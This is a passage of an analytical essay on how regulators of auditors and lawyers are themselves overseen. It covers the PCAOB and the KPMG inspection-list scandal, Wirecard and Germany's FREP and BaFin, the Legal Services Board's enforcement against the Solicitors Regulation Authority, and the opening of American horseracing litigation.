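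As the SEC began to investigate, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it collapsed, as the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* recounts. Three years later, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. Andersen had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

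Prosecutors had treated Andersen as a single actor, which Bovens lists as one way of dealing with the problem of many hands. The prosecution punished Andersen far more severely than the profession's own system had ever punished a large firm, but prosecutors could hardly repeat it because only four large firms remained: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (now EY), KPMG and PwC. When prosecutors found in 2005 that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, they took $456 million from the firm and let it stay in business. A conviction might have left big companies with only three auditors to choose from, and fewer in practice, since a company cannot hire an auditor that is also doing certain other work for it.

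### A private body with public powers

Congress might not have replaced self-regulation without a lucky change in control of the Senate. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* describes how a Republican senator left his party over tax cuts and school funding seven months before Enron's bankruptcy, giving the Democrats control. Paul Sarbanes therefore replaced Phil Gramm as chairman of the Banking Committee. Gramm championed deregulation, and his wife sat on Enron's board.

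The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), legally a private non-profit corporation. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing listed companies, and they can appeal to the SEC.

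Congress allowed the board to let the trade body keep writing auditing standards. But in April 2003 the board decided to write them itself, because it thought this fitted its mission of restoring confidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog Board to Set Audit Rules*.

Listed companies fund most of the PCAOB's work through a levy in proportion to their market value. The amount a company pays does not depend on which auditor it uses or what the board's inspectors find. Stockbrokers have also paid a share since 2010, when Congress extended the board's powers to their auditors. Audit firms can no longer refuse to pay for an awkward investigation, as they did in 2000. But the SEC approves the board's budget, so a hostile SEC can restrict its funding.

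The levy pays only for the overseer. Each company still pays its own auditor, although a committee of independent directors now chooses it. The act also bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. In a later experiment in India, the firms being checked no longer chose or paid their auditors.

### What the deficiency rate measures

The PCAOB's inspectors check the files of a sample of audits to see whether the work supports the auditor's opinion. The most widely quoted result is the Part I.A deficiency rate, named after a section of the inspection report. It is the percentage of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls. Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025) gives the rates for all firms, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary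 Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) adds the earlier figures for the Big Four.

| Inspection year | All firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

In 2025 the Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8 per cent. Deloitte and EY each had 5 per cent, PwC 9 and KPMG 13, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were both above 30 per cent. The rate was much higher for audits of stockbrokers. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported faults in 66 per cent of those inspected in 2025.

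These figures don't estimate the share of all audits that are bad, because inspectors choose most of their sample by looking for risk. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't mean that a fifth of all accounts are false. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the audit industry's own Center for Audit Quality, reports that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. But corrections are a poor test of auditing too, because a company can only correct an error that somebody has found, and Enron went years without correcting its accounts.

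### Were the 2025 results too good?

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the firms improved as much as the latest figures suggest. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates odds of about 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the fall in the Big Four's combined rate from 20 to 8 per cent. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. EY's rate fell from 37 to 5 per cent in two years.

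His second piece of evidence is the dates on the reports. In 2025 all four were dated the same day in February and published together in March. In 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated May, PwC's June and EY's late July, and the PCAOB published all four in August. A firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to contest the findings with the board. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer suspects that the board dropped some of the inspectors' findings after the firms objected. He thinks an SEC review is a less likely explanation, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report while the review was under way.

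He admits that this is speculation about a secret process. His calculation rules out only luck, and the rate could also have fallen without better auditing or any interference if inspectors had picked easier audits in 2025. The PCAOB could resolve some of this uncertainty by explaining the improvement, as it tried to do a year earlier in *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Kramer found no such study with the new results. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said publicly whether the three stayed out of decisions about EY's report.

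Outsiders struggle to judge because Congress made parts of the inspections confidential. The public reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient. Criticism of an audit firm's quality controls stays private if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* notes that disciplinary cases also remain confidential until they settle or end. A shareholder can therefore learn that 13 per cent of KPMG's inspected audits had serious gaps, but not whether her own company's audit was one of them. The company's audit committee can ask the firm directly, and Kramer urges committees to do so.

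### Do inspections make audits better?

A falling deficiency rate doesn't show that inspections improve audits, because firms may just learn what inspectors look for. Better evidence comes from abroad, where some countries let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States and others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in 2016 and found that auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences did not exist before inspections began.

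In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used the staggered start of the inspection programme to find that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began. They took this as a sign that investors trusted the reported earnings more. Neither study shows how many frauds the inspections prevented, but together they are strong evidence that the inspections are more than paperwork.

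The PCAOB's published reports may do less good than its inspection visits. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies seemed to ignore the reports when choosing an auditor, although they had taken some account of the old peer reviews. If so, audit firms improved because of the inspectors, and perhaps the threat of discipline, rather than from fear of losing clients.

### KPMG gets the list

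In 2015, after poor inspection results, KPMG hired a PCAOB official named Brian Sweet. He brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that his former colleagues planned to inspect. Over the next two years KPMG obtained more lists from sources inside the PCAOB, including Jeffrey Wada, an inspector who was hoping for a job at the firm. In 2016 senior partners had staff reopen the files of audits on the list and improve them before the inspectors arrived.

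A KPMG partner who had received advance warning of an inspection reported the scheme in early 2017. KPMG dismissed those involved, including the head of its American audit business. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million, partly because its auditors had also cheated on training exams. A jury convicted Wada and a KPMG partner that year, though an appeal court later narrowed the fraud law that prosecutors had relied on.

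PIP's employees hid the wrong silicone when they knew an auditor was coming, and KPMG did much the same to the PCAOB. The KPMG case also shows how the PCAOB's need for expertise can compromise it. People who can judge a bank's audit have usually worked for a large audit firm, and many will want to return to one for a higher salary.

### The President's control over the board

Congress tried to protect the board from politics as well as from accountants. The SEC could remove a board member only for good cause, and everyone in the later litigation assumed that the same limit applied to the President's power to remove SEC commissioners. After the board criticised a small Nevada accountancy firm, the firm and a campaign group, the Free Enterprise Fund, challenged the arrangement in court.

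In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that two layers of protection from dismissal left the President unable to supervise officials who carry out the law. Both sides agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever its legal form, so the court did not decide how much power a truly private regulator can hold, a question later raised in litigation over American horseracing. The court kept the PCAOB and removed only its members' protection, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. The dissenting justices thought the majority had put the job security of many other independent officials at risk for little practical gain.

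This is an improvement by Bovens's democratic test, because voters choose a President whose appointees can direct the board. But it also makes the board's strictness depend on elections. The SEC dismissed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, under a Democratic President, and began replacing the other members. It has replaced all but one of the board's members under President Trump, and Kramer reports that it has also cut the PCAOB's budget and staff.

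In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed the provision. Supporters thought the SEC could do the same work without a separate body whose chair earned more than $600,000 a year. Opponents replied that the SEC would have to rebuild the inspection staff and renegotiate access to auditors in other countries, including China, which had not let the PCAOB in until 2022. There is a reasonable case for having one public agency answer for audit failures, but it would have been stronger if the bill had guaranteed the inspectors' funding after they moved to the SEC.

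The SEC's new appointees are now changing the PCAOB from within. In June 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to overhaul inspections and a new standard on firms' quality controls (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the appointment of 12 people to the council. In August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Kramer quotes a law firm telling auditors that there has "never been a better time" to challenge inspectors' findings.

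### Wirecard and Germany's two tiers

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, joined Germany's leading share index in September 2018. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, and it filed for insolvency three days later. The missing sum was more than the total net profit Wirecard had reported from 2010 to 2018.

Wirecard said much of its income came through partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which handled payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence. Trustees supposedly held the resulting cash. EY approved the accounts every year up to 2018. The *Financial Times* later reported that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money.

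Besides the body that supervised auditors, Germany had two that checked listed companies' accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private association set up in 2005, examined the accounts first. BaFin, the public financial regulator, could take over if a company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work. Like the PCAOB, FREP was funded by a levy on listed companies, so fear of losing a client cannot explain what it missed.

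The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, to investigate. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) covers only the supervision of accounts in this case. The reviewers warned that they could not entirely avoid hindsight.

FREP relied on voluntary cooperation. It told ESMA that companies spoke to it more openly because its experts had long practical experience and it could not punish anyone. In 15 years, companies had refused to cooperate in only 33 of 1,537 examinations. This approach probably worked well for honest mistakes, but a company that is forging its records can cooperate fully by handing over the forgeries.

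In December 2014 FREP chose Wirecard's latest accounts for a routine examination that lasted two years. During that time the *Financial Times* ran a series questioning the company's accounting, an anonymous research group accused it of fraud and money laundering, and a whistle-blower wrote to FREP. FREP found nothing wrong. When BaFin asked in February 2017 about new allegations in a German magazine, FREP replied that it had already considered the available information. It did not select any of the next three years' accounts for examination, and BaFin did not ask it to.

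BaFin investigated Wirecard's critics in 2016 and again in February 2019, looking into whether investors were manipulating the market by betting against the shares. It then banned such bets for two months, with ESMA's approval. But in February 2019 it also asked FREP to examine Wirecard's 2018 half-year accounts. FREP and BaFin did not extend that examination to the foreign partner companies until October 2019, although the press had questioned the partner business early that year.

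### Each waits for the other

After the collapse, BaFin's president argued that the law had required BaFin to leave the first examination to FREP. FREP replied that it had neither the duty nor the powers to investigate crime. ESMA found that the two bodies understood each other's roles differently, and the rules made it easy for both to wait.

BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about it, but it needed details of the examination to form those doubts. ESMA found that BaFin had not asked for precise enough information and that FREP had not supplied it. Only the public prosecutor could carry out a full forensic investigation of suspected fraud, and the prosecutor relied partly on FREP and BaFin to report suspicions. Both bodies thought the law required strong evidence before they reported, and ESMA doubted that they had the power to get that evidence. BaFin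 notified the prosecutor on 18 June 2020, after EY had told it that confirmations of the €1.9 billion were false.

Secrecy made this worse, because the body supervising auditors could not tell FREP or BaFin about any rule breaches it found at EY. Within BaFin, the team responsible for accounts missed press articles that had sharply moved Wirecard's share price, and another team did not pass on a relevant complaint. Scott's argument for redundancy assumes that one forum may notice what another has missed. Here several forums had some of the evidence, but each was waiting for another to act or could not share what it knew.

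BaFin's defence is weaker than FREP's, because BaFin could ask for an examination whenever it saw specific signs of an error, as it did in 2019. FREP had fewer powers, but ESMA judged its examination of the 2014 accounts severely deficient, partly because FREP was not sceptical enough of the company's explanations. ESMA was also concerned about BaFin's independence. Some of the staff who monitored the market had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail that the ministry could have influenced its decisions, though ESMA found no evidence that it had.

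Several officials lost their jobs. The head of the body supervising auditors was forced out after he admitted trading Wirecard shares while that body was looking into EY's work, and BaFin's president left in early 2021. Olaf Scholz, the finance minister, who became chancellor in December 2021, told a parliamentary inquiry that the government was not responsible.

### Who can the shareholders sue?

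In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain other important businesses for two years. It also fined five individual auditors. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine, but the firm could keep its existing clients. None of the money from the fines went to shareholders.

About 50,000 shareholders claimed €8.5 billion in Wirecard's insolvency, but only €650 million was available to distribute, according to Fiedler (2025), in *BGH*. Even with no other creditors, the shareholders would have received about eight cents per euro. In November 2025 Germany's Bundesgerichtshof ruled that they rank behind ordinary creditors. Degen (2026) considers that the ruling significantly weakened shareholders' rights.

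Shareholders also sued BaFin and lost. The Bundesgerichtshof ended one leading case in January 2024. Under German law, BaFin supervises only in the public interest, so an investor can generally claim only if BaFin's officials abused their office. The Court of Justice of the European Union had accepted the same kind of rule in *Paul*, the case about the failed German bank.

EY is therefore the only defendant with enough money to be worth suing. Under German law an auditor's main duty is to the company that hired it, and an outside investor usually has to prove something close to deliberate or reckless wrongdoing. Thousands of investors tried to combine their claims in a model case, in which a court decides common questions once for everyone. Bavaria's highest court, the BayObLG (2025), ruled that EY did not belong in it, because model cases covered false information given to the market, and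 Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts.

The Bundesgerichtshof upheld that ruling, Knauth's *Bundesgerichtshof* (2026) reported in October. Investors can still sue EY separately for failing in its duties as an auditor, and *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that their lawyers welcomed the decision because it lets suspended suits resume. A bank that had lent to Wirecard had already won a similar point in February, according to Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026). But more than six years after the collapse, no court has finally decided whether EY must compensate investors.

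Better evidence may now emerge, because the Bundesgerichtshof has ordered EY to let Wirecard's insolvency administrator see its audit files, as heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reported. The judgment, published by WPK (2026), records that an accountant appointed to investigate could not understand how EY had given the 2016 accounts a clean opinion. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two others began in December 2022, and the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

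### The end of the two-tier system

Germany's parliament passed a law in 2021 that closed FREP at the end of that year and made BaFin solely responsible for examining listed companies' accounts. BaFin no longer has to wait for a private body or rely on a company's cooperation. It can demand documents from companies and their auditors, question people and, with a judge's permission, search premises. The law also restricted share trading by BaFin's employees.

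Listed companies must also now change their audit firm at least every ten years. The cap on an auditor's liability to the company for negligence rose from €4 million to €16 million, and it no longer applies to gross negligence.

Under the new system, BaFin can no longer excuse inaction by saying that another body had to act first. But the system also lacks the second opinion that a working FREP could have provided, so a mistake by BaFin may go unnoticed for longer. Companies still pay their auditors. BaFin still supervises only in the public interest, so shareholders generally cannot claim compensation if it fails to use its new powers.

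## Solicitors in England and Wales: a regulator placed over other regulators

In England and Wales, the *Legal Services Act 2007*, which followed an independent review by Sir David Clementi, left the legal professions' own regulators in place and put a new public body, the Legal Services Board (LSB), over them. Germany later did the opposite after Wirecard, replacing two tiers of supervision with one.

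The Legal Services Board (LSB) oversees nine approved regulators, which together regulate more than 197,000 lawyers. Most cover a single profession. For example, the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, by far the largest group. Solicitors are the lawyers most people hire to buy a house, write a will or bring a claim.

A professional body that promotes lawyers' interests has a conflict of interest if it also disciplines them. The act therefore requires each approved regulator to take its regulatory decisions independently of its work representing lawyers, as far as is reasonably practicable. Each regulator must also give its regulatory staff adequate resources and let them complain to the LSB if they think anyone is compromising their independence.

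The approved regulator for solicitors officially remains their professional body, the Law Society, which has delegated regulation to the SRA. The Legal Services Board's *Statement of Censure in respect of the Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026) explains that any enforcement action must still be directed to the approved regulator. The Law Society therefore formally receives orders about work it is supposed to leave to the SRA.

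### The LSB's powers

The LSB assesses each regulator's leadership, approach and day-to-day work. If it finds serious problems, it can use six formal powers of increasing severity.

| Power | What it allows | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets | Set targets, or make the regulator set them | SRA, March 2026 |
| Directions | Order specific steps, which the High Court can enforce | SRA, May 2025 |
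| Public censure | Publish a formal criticism | Law Society, 2018; SRA, March 2026 |
| Fine | Penalise certain breaches of the rules | None listed since 2021 |
| Intervention | Take over a regulatory function or give it to someone else | None listed since 2021 |
| Cancellation | Recommend that the government withdraw approval | None listed since 2021 |

The last three rows rely on *Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)*, the Legal Services Board's running record of its enforcement work. The record also includes gentler measures, such as the Bar Standards Board's voluntary promises in 2025 to meet targets for its reforms.

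The LSB can fine a regulator only for breaking a direction, the rules on independence or the rules on practising fees, which lawyers pay for permission to work. It cannot fine the SRA simply for missing a performance target or for overlooking a fraud, even through carelessness. It would first have to issue a direction and then show that the SRA had disobeyed it.

The LSB can take over any of a regulator's work only if it is satisfied that targets, directions, censure and fines would not be enough. If it is satisfied that taking over would not be enough either, it can recommend cancellation, and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, then decides. The act also requires the LSB to take into account the benefits of settling matters informally and the principle that it should not use these powers unless the regulator behaved unreasonably. Parliament therefore built in some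 of the slowness for which people later criticised the LSB.

### Axiom Ince

Axiom Ince grew quickly by merging with two struggling law firms, Ince and Plexus Legal. Like most firms, it kept clients' money, such as the price of a house they were about to buy, in an account separate from its own. The SRA closed the firm on 3 October 2023. According to the Legal Services Board's *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review*, about £60 million of clients' money was missing and about 1,400 people lost their jobs. The Serious Fraud Office opened an investigation in November 2023.

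The LSB commissioned a review from Carson McDowell, a law firm in Northern Ireland that the SRA does not regulate, and published it in October 2024. The firm concluded that the SRA had not acted "adequately, effectively and efficiently" and had not taken all the steps it could or should have.

One of the SRA's missed chances came a year before the collapse, in October 2022, when Axiom Ince reported concerns about a former employee and the SRA sent in investigators. SRA policy was that investigators should routinely check whether a firm was following the accounts rules, even when investigating something else. Legal Futures' *Axiom Ince report* quotes Carson McDowell's finding that the SRA "did not carry out an effective inspection" of the client account. A proper check might have exposed the problem, although how much money it would have saved depends on when the money left the account.

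Carson McDowell also criticised the SRA's general approach to solicitors' accounts as reactive. It recommended, according to the Law Gazette, that no firm should be able to practise for many years without a visit or any contact from the SRA. It also called for every firm to submit an accountant's report each year, which the SRA had stopped requiring.

The SRA did not apologise. *Unapologetic SRA dismisses Axiom Ince report as “opinion”*, in Legal Futures, reports that the regulator's leaders complained that Carson McDowell had not used "the standard of proof", which they thought made it very difficult to establish facts. Legal Futures noted that the report said only that it had not applied a criminal standard. Paul Philip, then the chief executive, called the case a well-disguised suspected fraud and said anyone looking for someone to blame should blame the people under criminal investigation.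 The SRA also argued that it was "unrealistic to expect regulation to prevent all harms", a reply the Law Gazette thought petulant.

The SRA cannot realistically be expected to stop every dishonest solicitor. But the point about proof is weak, because Carson McDowell was judging how well the SRA had done its job, not accusing it of a crime. TÜV Rheinland also blamed a concealed fraud for what its auditors missed at the breast implant maker PIP. That defence is hard to accept when an organisation's own policy called for a check that might have uncovered the fraud.

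Before it could issue directions, the LSB had to consult the Lord Chancellor, the competition authority, a consumer panel and the head of the judiciary, and hear from the SRA and the Law Society. It issued the directions on 27 May 2025, almost 20 months after the SRA had closed the firm. They gave the SRA a year to improve its governance, risk handling and supervision of firms, including those that hold client money or take over other firms. Legal Futures' *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince* reports that Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, told the SRA "to take accountability" for its failings.

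### SSB Law

SSB Law, a Sheffield firm, borrowed heavily to bring claims for thousands of clients, many over faulty cavity wall insulation. It went into administration in January 2024 with debts of more than £200 million. Many former clients then faced demands for substantial legal costs, according to the Legal Services Board's *LSB to act after review finds SRA failed to protect consumers*.

The SRA had far more warning about SSB than about Axiom Ince. The Legal Services Board's *Solicitors regulator censured over failures to protect SSB Law consumers* counts more than 100 reports raising concerns between January 2019 and March 2024. Yet in April 2023 an SRA investigation concluded that SSB was financially stable. The firm owed £128 million to companies that fund lawsuits, one of which charged 32 per cent interest a year, according to Legal Futures' *We messed up*.

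Carson McDowell reviewed this case too, and the LSB published the report in October 2025. SRA teams had not shared what they knew, so nobody recognised the pattern in the complaints. The SRA had accepted SSB's assurances about its finances and relied on documents the firm chose to hand over, although the SRA had legal powers to demand evidence. It had also failed to act on concerns its own staff raised.

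This time the SRA apologised and accepted every recommendation. The LSB censured it on 5 March 2026 and ordered it to publish performance targets within seven days. Canadian Lawyer's *UK Legal Services Board sanctions Solicitors Regulation Authority* quotes Sarah Rapson, the SRA's chief executive, who said the targets would cover identifying risks earlier, using resources better and acting faster.

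The censure over SSB was only the second the LSB had issued, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Services Board formally issues SRA with censure over SSB*. The first went to the Law Society in 2018, over arrangements that could have interfered with the SRA's independence. A censure carries no direct penalty, so its effect depends on embarrassment. In SSB's case the apology came months before the censure, which suggests that publishing a detailed review may have had at least as much effect.

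### Who compensated the clients

Axiom Ince's clients could turn to the Compensation Fund, which mainly replaces client money that a solicitor has stolen or failed to account for. Solicitors and their firms pay into the fund, and the Law Gazette reported that a 270 per cent rise in their contributions would cover the loss.

This is much better for victims than what New Zealand's homeowners or the women with PIP implants had, because a client does not need to prove that the SRA owed a duty of care or that its investigators were careless. But honest solicitors who had nothing to do with the fraud or the SRA's supervision pay the bill. They have a strong financial reason to want a better regulator but cannot easily move to one.

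SSB's clients faced bills for legal costs, and most had not lost deposited money. The censure and the performance targets gave them nothing. The LSB's enforcement powers do not allow it to order compensation, and a regulator would pay any fine to the LSB.

### PM Law and the limits of an action plan

In February 2026, while the SRA was still carrying out the directions, it closed the PM Law group, which had 26 offices and traded under more than 30 names. The SRA's *Jenner & Block review of PM Law pre-intervention handling* (2026) describes an investigation into a sophisticated fraud involving client funds. Rose's *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law* (2026) puts the combined loss of client money at PM Law and Axiom Ince at around £100 million, which implies about £40 million at PM Law.

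The SRA asked another law firm, Jenner & Block, to examine what the SRA had known. As with SSB, different parts of the SRA held information about the group, but nobody put it together in time.

Meanwhile, consultants were checking whether the SRA had obeyed the LSB's directions, the first the LSB had ever issued. The Berkeley Partnership's *LSB Section 32 Directions* (2026) found that the SRA had completed 48 of the 60 steps in its action plan and partly completed five. The other seven were not yet due or needed someone else's approval. But the consultants saw little evidence so far that the new procedures helped the SRA to notice risks earlier or act on them more consistently.

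PM Law's troubles began well before the reforms, so its collapse is not a fair test of them. The consultants' findings are still worrying, because a regulator could complete every step it had promised and still miss dishonest firms. The findings also make a fine hard to justify, because the LSB would have to show that the SRA had broken a direction, and the consultants found five steps only partly complete but graded none as unmet.

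Beyond better supervision, they recommended that the SRA set a timetable for deciding whether law firms should hold client money at all. If an independent company held the money instead, a dishonest solicitor would find it harder to steal, and the SRA would depend less on its investigators catching the theft.

In September 2026 the LSB announced additional performance targets and criticised the SRA board's "standard of leadership and accountability". New Law Journal's *SRA to face increased enforcement* (2026) adds that the SRA must combine its promises into a single plan and provide more frequent independent evidence that the reforms are working. The SRA told the Law Gazette that it had made "meaningful progress" but accepted that it had more to do.

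The SRA's board has also come under pressure from solicitors. Some want a vote of no confidence in it, and the Law Society's annual meeting in October did not settle whether to hold one (Rose, 2026, *Row over vote of no confidence in SRA to rumble on*). *Head of CPS and health regulator named new SRA chair* (Legal Futures, 2026) reported in the same month that the new chair would be Caroline Corby, who chairs the body that oversees the regulators of health professionals. The SRA now proposes to supervise the risks posed by firms and the market, as well as individuals, from 2027 to 2030 (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for “comprehensive regulatory supervision function”*).

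### Why the SRA is so hard to replace

If the LSB recommended cancellation and the Lord Chancellor agreed, another body would have to regulate solicitors. The act allows solicitors who consent to be transferred to another approved regulator, if that regulator also consents, or to the LSB itself. But the other regulators oversee much smaller professions, and the LSB has a budget for only 46.5 full-time staff. Whoever took over would probably have to hire most of the SRA's employees, so the same investigators might continue their work for a different regulator.

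Both the SRA and the LSB know this, so cancellation is a weak threat. The FAA has a similar difficulty with Boeing. Competing regulators, as in the proposed regulatory markets for AI, would make it easier to remove a bad one, but only if the others could take on its clients.

Intervention is more realistic because the LSB can take over one function and leave the rest. It could, for example, appoint another organisation to supervise firms that hold client money, while the SRA continued to train and discipline solicitors. The new supervisor would still need experienced staff, but far fewer of them.

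The Securities and Exchange Commission can dismiss the members of the board that oversees American auditors and keep the board's inspectors working. The act does not expressly give the LSB a similar power over the SRA's directors. Replacing the directors would be much less disruptive than replacing the SRA, and the LSB could threaten it credibly. If Parliament revises the act, adding this power would probably be more useful than adding another financial penalty, since solicitors would be likely to pay any large fine through their practising fees. However, if its directors fear dismissal, the SRA may become too cautious or too attentive to the LSB's politics.

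### Who oversees the LSB

Richard Lloyd, a former director of the Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed the LSB in the Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (July 2026). He concluded that the LSB "has lost its way in recent years". He found that it had taken on too many projects, including policy work that belonged to ministers or to the regulators, and had supervised those regulators less well than Parliament could reasonably expect.

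Lloyd's most serious criticism concerns the LSB's performance assessments. The LSB had identified some weaknesses at the SRA, but its ratings did not show how bad they were, even as major failures were becoming apparent. Lloyd warned that a regulator could meet every procedural requirement and still not reduce harm to consumers. The Berkeley Partnership had just raised a similar doubt about the SRA's action plan.

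The LSB's chair, Monisha Shah, replied that the board accepted its "responsibility in the failure of the system" to protect consumers (Legal Services Board, 2026).

Lawyers' organisations have long complained that they pay for two layers of regulation. In an earlier government review, the Law Society and the Bar Standards Board wanted ministers to scale back the LSB and perhaps eventually abolish it, according to Legal Futures' *LSB set to survive government review despite best efforts of frontline bodies*. Lloyd heard that some regulators applying to change their rules received overlapping questions from different LSB teams, and that small regulators found the performance assessments a heavy burden. Lloyd also heard that the LSB's enforcement could add a second set of progress reports after a regulator had already begun to fix a problem.

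The direct cost of the second layer is small. The LSB's budget for 2025–26 was £5.7 million, or about £29 per lawyer, which it recovers through a levy on the approved regulators. The Compensation Fund costs about £40 million a year, and ten years of the LSB at its current budget would cost slightly less than the money missing from Axiom Ince. These figures exclude the time regulators spend answering the LSB's questions. They also don't show that the LSB prevents any losses, and Lloyd found little proof that it does. But the recent failures are a better reason to make the second layer work than to remove it, because the SRA missed the warnings about SSB for years and an outside review commissioned by the LSB explained how this happened.

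Calls for less paperwork and for earlier intervention do not necessarily conflict. Lloyd proposes that the LSB demand less of regulators that perform well and pay closer attention to those that do not. This is sensible if the LSB can tell which regulators are performing well, but its assessments of the SRA give some reason to doubt that it can.

The LSB answers to the Ministry of Justice. The Lord Chancellor appoints its chair and most of its board, and must agree to the levy. Officials meet regularly with the LSB, and ministers write to its chair, but the ministry does not publish the results. Some people told Lloyd they could not see how the ministry held the LSB to account, and others thought it did so too gently, especially over spending. He recommended more openness, and noted that the Treasury already publishes the priorities it sets for the Financial Conduct Authority.

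Under his terms of reference, Lloyd could not consider whether the LSB should exist. He asked the ministry to review the whole system by 2029 and replace it during the next Parliament. Sarah Sackman, the justice minister, told the Law Gazette that wider changes to the law were "a subject for another day".

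## American horseracing: how much power the Constitution lets a private regulator hold

American courts, unlike British ones, can strike down laws passed by the national legislature. In Britain, a court challenge to Parliament's right to give the Solicitors Regulation Authority its powers would therefore fail. In the United States, racehorse owners and trainers, racetracks and several states have been asking courts since 2021 to strike down the law that gave thoroughbred racing a national private regulator.

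Their main argument is the private nondelegation doctrine. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law and the President the power to carry it out. Judges have concluded that a private body may use these powers only under a public agency's control. "Those who govern the People must be accountable to the People," Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote in the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), and voters cannot remove a private company's directors.

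### Two coal laws

In 1935 Congress passed a law to stop coal companies from undercutting one another. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the country's miners, every other mine had to follow the agreement. A small company that could not survive on those hours could not appeal to a public official, because its larger competitors and the miners had made the decision. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936).

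Congress then tried a different arrangement for coal, in which local boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, the government's recent filing on horseracing, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) stress that the boards worked under the commission's supervision and that the commission set the final price. Coal companies influenced the rules for their competitors under both laws, but under the second a public body made the final decision.

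### A private regulator for racing

Thirty-eight state systems regulated American horseracing before 2020. For thoroughbreds, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act replaced them with national rules on doping, medication and track safety. Sutton cites a count of at least 850 racehorse deaths from racing injuries in 2024, so few people dispute that the sport needs a regulator.

Congress gave the job to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), a non-profit company incorporated in Delaware shortly before the act passed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, oversees it. Fees on the industry fund HISA, and a state can collect them itself or leave HISA to collect them. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with HISA and agree to obey its rules before they can take part in covered races.

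Five of the nine directors must come from outside the industry. A committee of independent members nominates them, and the FTC has no part in appointing them. It also cannot dismiss them, as Duncan (2026) explains in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the latest ruling from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Only the board can remove a director, by a two-thirds vote.

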